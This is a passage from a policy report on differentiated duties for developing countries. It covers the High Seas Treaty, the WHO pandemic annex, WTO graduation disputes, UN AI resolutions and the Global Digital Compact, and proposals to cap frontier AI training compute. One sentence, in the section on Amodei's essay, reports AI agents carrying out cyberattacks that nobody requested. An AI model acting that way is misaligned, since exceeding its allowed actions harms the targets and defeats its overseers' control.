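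Governments joined the High Seas Treaty quickly. Palau was the first to ratify, in January 2024, and the treaty reached the 60 ratifications it needed on 19 September 2025 (IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*). That took 27 months from adoption, compared with eleven years for the 1982 convention. The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026 with 81 parties, including the EU (PortNews' *High Seas Treaty enters into force with 81 ratifications* (2026)). Germany, Canada and Australia were among six countries that ratified in one week in September 2026, bringing the total to 100 (High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026)). Nigeria followed in November (allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026)).

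China, Japan and Brazil are also parties. The United States signed in 2023 but has not ratified. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus when governments adopted the text, and it did not sign. India had signed but not ratified when the treaty took effect.

The speed of ratification probably has more to do with how little the treaty demands than with its benefits. Each government still decides whether activities under its own control may go ahead after an environmental assessment, and a party that objects to a new protected area on certain grounds can opt out of its rules. Developing countries ratified before knowing how much the fund would pay, because the parties don't hold their first conference until January 2027. Donors helped a little with the cost of joining, with the EU offering 40 million euros in 2023 to support ratification and early work.

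The treaty doesn't define a "developed" party or say how a country becomes one. China calls itself a developing country, so by its own account it owes nothing to the special fund under the present rule, although it has one of the world's largest ocean research fleets. Negotiators avoided a quarrel over when a country should stop counting as developing, partly because little money depended on it.

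### Pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

Governments had to settle a more expensive exchange in the Pandemic Agreement, negotiated at the World Health Organization (WHO) after Covid-19. Laboratories in poorer countries had shared virus samples and genetic data early in the pandemic, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose by the end of 2021.

WHO's members had already faced a smaller version of this dispute. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the members agreed that flu vaccine makers receiving samples from WHO's laboratory network would sign contracts reserving part of their production in a pandemic. Together, companies also pay about 28 million dollars a year. The arrangement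 covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.

The Pandemic Agreement would extend benefit sharing to other dangerous pathogens. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its production of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices (Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*). WHO would distribute the products by risk and need.

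For example, a company making 100 million doses a month would aim to set aside 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. If companies with only half of world production signed up, WHO would get about 10% of the world's doses. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have more than two fifths of the world's people, so the result depends heavily on how many companies take part.

A WHO committee approved the Pandemic Agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The abstaining countries included Russia, Iran, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands and Egypt, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, did not attend because President Trump was taking it out of WHO (The Public's Radio's *The world now has its first ever pandemic treaty*).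 The withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

No country has been able to sign the agreement since then, because it cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, to which they left the details of the exchange. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law. Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and extended the talks to May 2027.

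Two proposals are on the table, and Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, described how each would work:

| | African countries' "federated" model | EU's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Where genetic data stays | With the country or a regional centre; users send in their analysis and receive only results | In a range of databases, including open ones |
| Access for companies | After accepting the holder's terms and signing a benefit contract with WHO | By several routes, with duties that vary by type of user |
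| Main objection | Could slow research in an emergency | Lets users obtain data anonymously and avoid sharing benefits |

More than 80 developing countries in the pandemic talks want standard contracts agreed in advance, and want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their pandemic products to other makers (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called this a "transactional approach" and complained that an ideological annex was holding the whole agreement hostage. Indonesia's delegate answered that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to. Algeria, speaking for African countries, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

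Accounts of the EU's position differ. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that the EU opposed the standard contracts. Buder, in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, found that both models included binding contracts, with disagreement over when a company's duty to share benefits should begin. The timing matters because a company that already has the data has much less reason to sign.

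Both camps have trouble excluding people from information. Chinese scientists and an Australian colleague put the Covid-19 virus's genome online in January 2020, and within days the American company Moderna had used it to design a vaccine without needing a sample. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, expects companies to get data outside the system so often that they would have little reason to accept the system's terms. Pakistan replied that having data available somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries share faster when they can see what they get in return. Pakistan's argument is stronger for physical samples, which a government can withhold, than for genetic sequences, which any laboratory can publish.

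Knowledge Ecology International proposed that governments instead make market access conditional, letting a manufacturer register or sell pandemic products only if it had a binding agreement with WHO on supplying them. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban, since a government can control who sells in its market even when it cannot control who has the data. It could also reach American companies while the United States remains outside WHO. But governments would have to be willing to refuse a vaccine in an emergency, and companies might not believe they would.

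The ninth round of pandemic agreement talks since July 2025 ended without a deal on 13 November 2026. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators planned further rounds in January, February and March.

Developing countries can still withhold the agreement until the benefits are definite, which is leverage the non-nuclear states lost when they extended the nuclear treaty indefinitely in 1995. But the delay means that nobody has any benefits yet, or any new duty to share samples. Rich governments accepted the 20% target but have mostly resisted binding their companies in advance. Graduation has hardly come up, because WHO would distribute the products by need rather than by a list of countries.

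### Who counts as developing at the WTO

More than 150 clauses in WTO agreements give developing countries longer deadlines, lighter obligations or technical help. Members call this special and differential treatment. About two thirds of the WTO's 166 members have declared themselves developing.

In February 2019 the United States proposed to withhold this treatment in future negotiations from any country that met one of four tests:

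- membership of the OECD, or an application to join it
- membership of the G20 group of large economies
- a high income per person, as the World Bank defines it
- at least 0.5% of world trade in goods

India and South Korea would both have failed the G20 and trade tests, although income per person that year was about 2,100 dollars in India and about 32,000 dollars in South Korea. China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied that income per person and the number of poor people mattered more than a country's total size. The United States argued that a large country can distort a world market even if its people are poor. The two sides disagreed about what to measure, and consensus rules let either side block the other.

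In 2019 Brazil and South Korea each agreed to stop seeking special treatment as developing countries in future WTO talks, though both kept the rights they already had. Brazil did so in March in return for American support for its bid to join the OECD. South Korea announced its decision in October, after President Trump threatened in July to stop treating some countries as developing if the WTO did not change its rules.

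China followed on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that it would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the treatment it has under existing agreements. It gave up less than its size suggests, because other members had denied it some of the usual privileges when it joined in 2001. For example, its ceiling for one kind of farm subsidy is 8.5% of the value of production, whereas other developing countries generally have 10% and rich ones 5%. Still, the pledge rules out future claims by the country that rich members complained about most.

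China has not accepted a general rule for graduation. At a WTO meeting in September 2026, it opposed using "objective criteria" to decide which countries are eligible and proposed assessing developing countries' needs instead. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and the African countries agreed that simple numbers could not capture such varied needs, according to Jiao's *中方世贸组织改革提案关于发展的建议获成员积极回应* (2026), a report by China's state news agency. Japan, the EU and Britain welcomed further discussion of needs assessments. A month later, prospects for agreement in the wider reform talks were poor, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

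WTO members have found thresholds easier to agree on when they apply to one subject. The WTO's 2022 agreement on fishing subsidies lets a developing country report some information less often if it catches no more than 0.8% of the world's marine fish. But India, a large fishing country, asked for a 25-year exemption from limits on subsidies that encourage overfishing, and members have still not agreed on those limits. Some AI proposals also set a threshold, based on the computing power used in training.

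### Letting each country sort its own duties

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, which WTO members concluded in 2013, differentiates measure by measure. It contains about three dozen measures to speed goods through customs, such as publishing import rules online. Rich countries had to apply all of them when it took effect in February 2017. Each developing country went through the following steps:

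1. It compared its customs service with the agreement, often with help from the WTO or the World Bank.
2. It put each measure in one of three categories. Category A measures applied at once, or a year later in the least developed countries. Category B measures needed only more time, and Category C measures needed both time and outside help.
3. It sent the WTO its lists, its dates for B and C, and a description of the help it needed. Other members could not move a measure to a different category.
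4. For each C measure, it arranged help with donors and then gave a final date. Most developing countries had until August 2019 to do this, and the least developed had until August 2022.
5. If it was going to miss a date, it could ask for more time. A first extension of up to 18 months was automatic, or up to three years for the least developed countries.
6. If it still could not apply a C measure, a group of five experts would examine the case, and for a time no member could start a trade dispute over it.

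An imaginary country's lists might include these entries:

| Measure | Category | Date | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish import rules online | A | February 2017 | None |
| Process papers before a ship arrives | B | January 2020 | None |
| Let traders file all forms in one place | C | December 2023 | Software and training |

A country that still lacks the capacity to apply a measure does not have to apply it until it acquires that capacity. The ozone treaty's finance clause offered no such automatic release. The donors' commitment is weaker, because they agreed to "facilitate" assistance on terms that both sides accept, with no fund of a set size.

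More than 150 WTO members have ratified the Trade Facilitation Agreement. By 2025, about 80% of commitments across the membership had reached their start dates. The share was 100% for rich countries, slightly over 80% for developing countries and about half for the least developed. These percentages are based on the dates governments gave and do not show whether customs officers follow the rules. WTO economists have estimated that the agreement raised world trade by about 230 billion dollars between 2017 and 2019.

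The largest developing countries claimed little of the delay and none of the aid, though self-sorting could have led every country to choose the slowest category. China put more than nine tenths of its measures in Category A and India about seven tenths, and neither put any in Category C. No one had to rule that they had graduated from developing-country status. Sorting by measure also allows for a country that is ready for one measure and far from ready for another, which a single list of developing countries cannot do.

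India blocked the agreement's formal adoption in July 2014 and relented that November, after other members gave firmer protection to its public food stocks. Even so, the duties were unusually easy to accept, because a country that clears goods faster lowers its own costs even if no other country does the same. Many countries would have gained enough from customs reform to join without any payment, and donors were helping to build something their own exporters would use. Governments have much less reason to be honest about which category they belong in when the duty is to give up a profitable activity.

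## What developing countries asked for on AI, 2023 to 2025

No draft in the United Nations talks on AI between 2023 and 2025 contained a binding limit on training, selling or using AI models, so developing countries negotiated over money, technology and a say in future rules. In the ocean, pandemic and trade talks, by contrast, governments were bargaining over specific duties.

### Who was missing from earlier AI agreements

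UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), examined which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and by G7 ministers, the statements from the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all seven, and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none.

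The count of 118 absent countries leaves out regional initiatives and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of that agency's members adopted. Most of the seven initiatives were voluntary statements, so a country lost no legal rights by being absent from them. The largest developing countries were not among the 118. China, India and Brazil, for example, belong to the G20 and signed the Bletchley declaration. The absent countries were mainly smaller and poorer states, which had no part in choosing the terms that later negotiators borrowed.

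The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and five Latin American countries. No government from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Those governments can join once the treaty is in force, but only by an invitation that every existing party agrees to.

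Parties to the convention must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party decides whether to apply the same rules to private companies or deal with them another way, and may exempt activities that protect its national security. The convention has no fund and no lighter duties for poorer countries. A country such as Ghana would join a treaty written by other governments and receive no money, although the duties would cost it fairly little.

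### Four General Assembly texts

The UN General Assembly became the main forum for countries outside the earlier initiatives. The first of its four main texts on civilian AI was resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed three months later. In September 2024 governments adopted the *Global Digital Compact* (GDC), a wider text on digital cooperation with a section on AI. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the two bodies provided for in the GDC.

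| Text | Who led it | Main requests | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States, with more than 120 co-sponsors | Regulate and test AI at home; help developing countries gain access to it | Without a vote |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China, with more than 140 co-sponsors | More finance, training and technology for developing countries | Without a vote |
| GDC, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia, as neutral co-facilitators | A scientific panel, a global dialogue and a study of ways to pay for training | By consensus |
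| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as neutral co-facilitators | Rules for the panel and the dialogue | Without a vote |

None of the four texts binds governments to do anything at home, which helps to explain why nobody forced a vote on them.

The first draft of the American resolution on AI, General Assembly resolution 78/265, listed 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, all members of the G77. By the day of adoption, more than 120 countries had joined the United States as sponsors, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024), including China, according to *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (DW, 2024).

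The longest paragraph of the American resolution lists 17 steps that governments should encourage, such as testing AI systems before release, letting users report faults and labelling AI-made content. Another paragraph lists seven ways to help developing countries, including computing resources, finance and technology transfer. The Assembly also called on every government to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, which is the closest thing to a limit on AI in any of the four texts.

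Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reported over 140 co-sponsors for the Chinese text, resolution 78/311. The resolution has much less on safeguards and much more on aid. It encourages governments, particularly those of developed countries "and those developing countries in a position to do so", to expand training, joint laboratories and technology sharing. China could count its own programmes under that phrase without accepting a duty to run them. The Assembly also asked Guterres for a report on the difficulties developing countries face, but told him to write it within existing resources.

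The two texts overlap more than their sponsors' rivalry would suggest. Both call for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's owner can refuse or set a price. Both also call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States had already used that phrase in its own resolution, though in the Chinese text it looks like a complaint about American limits on chip exports.

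### How the compact changed between drafts

The G77 set out its position on AI in May 2023, at an early session of the Global Digital Compact (GDC) negotiations. In the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), Cuba, as the group's chair, was open to "norms, principles and regulatory standards on the use of AI" and asked for preferential access to advanced technology and help with training.

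By February 2024 Uganda had taken over as chair of the G77, and the group was less satisfied. It had repeatedly asked for technology transfer, but the co-facilitators' summary of the first year's discussions left it out. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), the G77 insisted on transfer "on favorable terms" and on a leading role for the UN. It also proposed an international framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies.

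The co-facilitators circulated their first full text, the zero draft, in April. The G77 called the draft's AI proposals "a good basis". These included a global AI fund, which the co-facilitators later weakened in stages.

| Version | Global AI fund | UN's role in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April 2024 | Secretary-General to create it, with a target of 100 million dollars at launch in 2025 | "central" |
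| First revision, May | The same, with an "initial amount" of 100 million | "vital" |
| Second revision, 26 June | Secretary-General to create it, with no sum | "critical" |
| Third revision, 11 July | No fund; Secretary-General invited to develop "innovative financing options" | "important" |
| Adopted text, 22 September | No fund; Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" | "important" |

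Even in the zero draft, the fund was modest. Contributions would have been voluntary, whereas the ozone treaty's first fund had 160 million dollars for three years and a fixed share for each donor. At roughly 30,000 dollars for an Nvidia H100 chip, 100 million dollars would buy about 3,300 chips, or 0.02% of the world's AI compute, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The drafters wanted the fund to help countries apply existing models to local data, train people and build data sets, and did not expect it to pay for training frontier models.

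The digital policy site Digital Watch noted the first retreat in *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, which listed "lighter language" on the fund and the removal of the initial sum.

The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline. According to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), the G77, the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected by 16 July. Because both rich and poor countries objected, the loss of the fund alone can't explain the objections.

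The adopted wording was partly better and partly worse for developing countries than the July text. Guterres had to take the advisory body's proposal for a global AI fund into account, so the fund remained under consideration. But the financing options now had to be voluntary, and he had to consult potential contributors about them. The co-facilitators also removed the words "especially in developing countries" from the sentence encouraging investment. Guterres delivered a report on the options in 2025, and the G77 welcomed it the following January.

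Aishwarya Narayanan's *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) describes the talks as highly contentious. It was published by the South Centre, a research organisation in Geneva that developing countries set up and run. Developed and developing countries disagreed over technology transfer, finance and intellectual property, as they had in earlier negotiations. Developed countries wanted companies and civil society to share in governing digital technology, while developing countries preferred governments to decide, with the UN at the centre. Developed countries also resisted new UN bodies, including those the advisory body had proposed. This makes them the most likely opponents of the fund, though Narayanan does not name the governments that blocked it.

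The blocs were not uniform. In February 2024, the G77 itself doubted that the compact needed new mechanisms for regular reviews. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) suggests further differences in its automatic summaries of another session that month, which may contain errors. In those summaries, Colombia defended a role for companies and civil society in governing the internet, and Bangladesh asked for digital sovereignty and for payments to people when companies use their data.

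Developing countries did better on technology transfer in the compact's general principles than in its AI section, which does not mention it. The second revision had no principle on technology transfer, but by September the principles included a promise to mobilise money, training and technology for developing countries. The transfers would again be "on mutually agreed terms", whereas in the ozone treaty governments had promised "fair and most favourable conditions".

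The zero draft referred to "benefit-sharing" from AI, but the co-facilitators removed these references in the first revision. In the June text, governments still promised to help developing countries build "AI talent, data and compute capacities", but by July this had become "AI capacities". The June text also aimed to give at least 80% of people basic digital skills and to bring the cost of basic broadband below 2% of poorer people's income. The adopted text replaced these targets with "maximum coverage" and prices that most people can afford.

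The language on safety weakened over the same months. The April text called for the scientific panel to report every six months and give early warning of dangers, and for the dialogue to promote safety standards from national AI safety summits. The September text dropped the early warnings and the summits. Governments agreed to share "best practices" and left standards to the organisations that write them. Poorer countries thus lost firm promises of help, and the countries with leading AI companies faced less scrutiny.

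The Assembly adopted the compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on UN reform and cooperation. Russia had proposed a late amendment on non-interference in countries' internal affairs. The Republic of Congo, speaking for the African states, moved to set the amendment aside, defending a text that had given those states much less than they asked for. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

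### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The compact left the rules for the two new bodies to a separate negotiation, which took most of a year. The Assembly agreed on them in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presented the consensus as a sign of broad support.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, with attention to geography, gender and levels of technological development. At most two may share a nationality, so the United States and China can hold no more than four seats between them. One co-chair is from a developed country and the other from a developing country. Each year the panel summarises existing research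 in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it cannot recommend a limit on AI.

Governments and others will meet at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The agenda includes safe AI systems, human rights, open-source models, and developing countries' shortage of computing power and skills. The co-chairs of the second meeting must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The UN General Assembly can then reconsider both the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session.

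Developing countries obtained a much more equal place in these bodies than they had in the seven earlier initiatives, but funding for their participation is less certain. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies from existing resources, and travel for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary donations. A ministry with two or three officials working on AI may struggle to send one to Geneva and also prepare a position.

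The G77 has also defended an older framework. UN summits in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 set digital development goals, which governments reviewed in 2025. During that review, the G77 said the compact must "reinforce, not replace" the older, government-controlled framework, which focuses on development.

### Seven kinds of request

Developing countries' requests on AI fall into seven kinds. The group wrote many of them for digital technology in general.

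| Request | Example of the wording | What the four texts provide |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and infrastructure | "increasing investment in digital infrastructures" (G77, February 2024) | Cooperation on "affordable compute resources", with no amount |
| Money | "adequate public and private financing" (resolution 78/311) | Voluntary options, no fund |
| Technology transfer | "transfer of technology on favorable terms" (G77, February 2024) | Transfer on mutually agreed terms |
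| Training | "capacity building for developing countries" (G77, May 2023) | Courses, workshops and partnerships, all voluntary |
| A voice in rule-making | "full and equal participation of all countries" (G77, February 2024) | A balanced panel and a dialogue open to all |
| Policy space | "prerogative to govern the digital sphere within their jurisdiction" (G77, February 2024) | Respect for "national policies and priorities" |
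| Freedom from trade restrictions | "ending discriminatory restrictions" (G77, May 2023) | A call for a non-discriminatory business environment |

The group came closest to getting what it wanted on voice and policy space, which required little from richer governments, and got least on money and technology, which someone would have to pay for.

In its statements of May 2023 and February 2024, the G77 asked for networks, connections and general digital infrastructure but did not mention computing power, which matters most for frontier AI. That probably reflects its members' circumstances, since 2.6 billion people still had no internet access when governments adopted the compact. Computing power appeared first in the American-led resolution of March 2024 and then in the co-facilitators' drafts of the compact. Some larger countries were already buying their own. India had committed 1.25 billion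 dollars to AI projects, including computing infrastructure, which was more than twelve times the proposed starting budget of the global fund.

Policy space means a government's freedom to choose its own rules and industrial policies. The main dispute was over data. Some governments require companies to store citizens' data in the country, partly to keep more of the resulting business at home. The South Centre (August 2024) urged negotiators to protect countries' ability to regulate cross-border data. The adopted text encourages cross-border data flows but also respects "applicable legal frameworks". A later South Centre paper, by an author named Danish, concludes that local storage rules remain possible.

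It is unclear how much the G77's request about trade concerned AI chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, seven months before the group complained of "discriminatory restrictions". But the group has used similar language about economic sanctions for decades, and Cuba, which spoke for it in 2023, has been under an American embargo since the 1960s. China had the most to gain from an end to chip controls, while many of the group's poorest members bought hardly any advanced chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply.

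The G77's wish for freedom from trade restrictions could conflict with some ways of enforcing an AI treaty. A ban on selling chips to countries outside the treaty, like the ozone treaty's trade ban, would be the kind of restriction the G77 wants governments to give up. The group might, however, view a ban agreed by treaty members differently from one imposed by Washington alone.

### Critics who found the compact too weak

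Danish points out that the compact does not oblige developed countries to transfer technology or train anyone, so both depend on what governments and companies choose to do. Narayanan adds that the whole compact is non-binding and that some governments were uncomfortable repeating its language in new UN resolutions within months of adopting it. Their reluctance makes the compact a weak basis for binding commitments.

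The South African technology news site TechCentral reported similar criticism from Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute. Gillwald said that compromises such as removing a solidarity fund for infrastructure had weakened the text because they ignored how the digital divide grows out of deeper inequality. While the talks were still under way, *Global digital compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, published in the online magazine Bot Populi, objected more broadly that leaving digital development to markets had produced neither shared growth nor effective self-regulation.

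The criticisms about money are hard to answer. Defenders can say that donors would not have accepted a mandatory fund and that a stronger text might have lost the consensus. But the ozone negotiators did obtain assessed contributions from reluctant donors, because China and India could refuse limits that the donors wanted. In the GDC talks, rich governments were not asking developing countries for any comparable concession, so they had little reason to pay. The criticisms about representation are less convincing, because the advisory body's proposals for a panel and a dialogue both survived.

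### Whether developing countries asked for exemption from safety limits

None of the four texts exempts developing countries from AI safety rules, and the G77 did not ask for an exemption in its statements of May 2023 and February 2024. In 2023 the group said it would explore common standards, provided that developing countries helped to write them and received help to apply them. Resolution 78/265 calls on every government to stop using AI systems that break human rights law, and no developing country forced a vote on it.

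Some developing countries wanted more rules. According to the automatic summaries of the February 2024 session, Costa Rica asked negotiators to separate safe from unsafe AI and regretted that no multilateral framework guided the development of the most advanced systems, and Bangladesh asked for AI to be safe, secure and explainable.

Two passages lean towards lighter duties for developing countries, though neither requests an exemption. In its February 2024 statement, the G77 wanted any global framework for AI to take account of "the particular needs of developing countries", which could later support a claim to lighter duties. In resolution 78/265, the General Assembly asked for safety standards that "promote, not hinder" access to the benefits of AI, particularly for developing countries. The United States wrote that resolution, which reflects the worry that safety rules would hold poorer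 countries back.

The lack of requests for exemptions is weak evidence of how developing countries would respond to a binding limit, because nobody had proposed one in the Assembly. In the climate talks, they accepted general duties in 1992 but firmly refused limits in 1995, when rich countries' numerical limits were being negotiated. A limit on frontier training would affect very few developing countries today, but India, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates might object to one they could reach within a few years.

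### Whether they invoked common but differentiated responsibilities

The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" does not appear in the two resolutions of 2024, in the compact's AI section or in resolution 79/325. The G77 did not use it either in its 2023 statement on AI or in its statement of 12 February 2024, which set out its priorities at some length. Individual governments may have raised the principle elsewhere in the talks, but the G77 did not base its case on it.

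The group instead asked for preferential access, which varies benefits between countries but not duties. The compact does allow governments to carry it out according to their "different national realities, capacities and levels of development". That clause covers rich and poor countries alike. It is closer to the Paris Agreement, which lets countries set their own contributions, than to the 1992 climate convention, which assigns duties by fixed lists of countries.

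Civil society groups have gone further. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (May 2026) asked governments to recognise CBDR as a "ground norm" of international AI governance. It cited the lasting harm from "extractivism in the digital economy", which it said falls mostly on the South. Developing countries made the same argument from past conduct about carbon emissions, and the Forum applies it to companies that take data and wealth from poorer countries.

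The G77 had reasons to be more cautious. It was asking for more AI, whereas the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) grew out of disputes over who should clean up pollution. The principle would also be awkward for China. When it was written, China could point to its short industrial history and low income per person to justify lighter duties on carbon emissions. Dividing AI duties by capability would put China in the same group as the United States.

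## Proposals for limits that bind mainly frontier AI states, 2023 to 2026

While governments at the UN adopted texts that set no binding limits on AI, researchers and the head of one AI company drafted proposals for limits. Most of these proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic calculation on a chip. The largest training runs in 2024 used about 10²⁶ operations.

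A compute threshold covers any country where someone trains a large enough model, whatever the country's income. Kyoto instead listed the countries with limits, and the nuclear treaty used a fixed date to decide which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states, so neither division could easily change. Regulators can also calculate how many operations a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

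Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for international training compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Domestic rules have set thresholds at or above the top of that range. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on models above 10²⁶.

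### Training under supervision

Some designs would let a company cross the threshold if it accepts oversight. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and 11 co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, whose rules on civilian AI meet international standards. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, compares the organization with the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. According to Scholefield and colleagues, companies would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, for which Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations.

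Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional" treaty that would cover military as well as civilian models. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management.

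Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrowed more directly from the nuclear treaty. The paper proposed an international agency to check how each country regulates frontier training, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let only compliant countries import the most advanced AI chips. The agreement would need very few members to start, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making those chips. It would not cover ordinary chips, and Belfield estimated that only about one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip.

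### A ban, with or without an end date

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop large training runs altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and consider a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of losing control of AI. Their draft treaty has these rules:

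- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025.
- Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored building.
- Governments must ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

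Training runs that use fewer than 10²² operations would need no approval. Sixteen H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The United States and China would form the governing council, and each could veto any decision. They would keep the limits until certain conditions held, which might include a long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency.

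In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a limit of this kind should end, using a hypothetical treaty in which NATO's members and China cap training compute. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke notes that a cap alone would not stop AI from improving, because developers would still find better training data and methods.

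### Slowing down without a treaty

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, started from companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The essay proposed three steps:

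1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with legal support from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wanted to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation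 on safety. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that these proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

### The designs compared

| Design | Bound at first | Bound later | Must take part | What other states give up | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | States that seek a certificate | Any state that wants to keep trading | No named states | Trade in AI goods with uncertified states | Members may bar goods made with their AI |
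| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Hosts of developers above the threshold | Any state whose developers cross it | United States and China | Some privacy for cloud companies and data centres | No set penalty |
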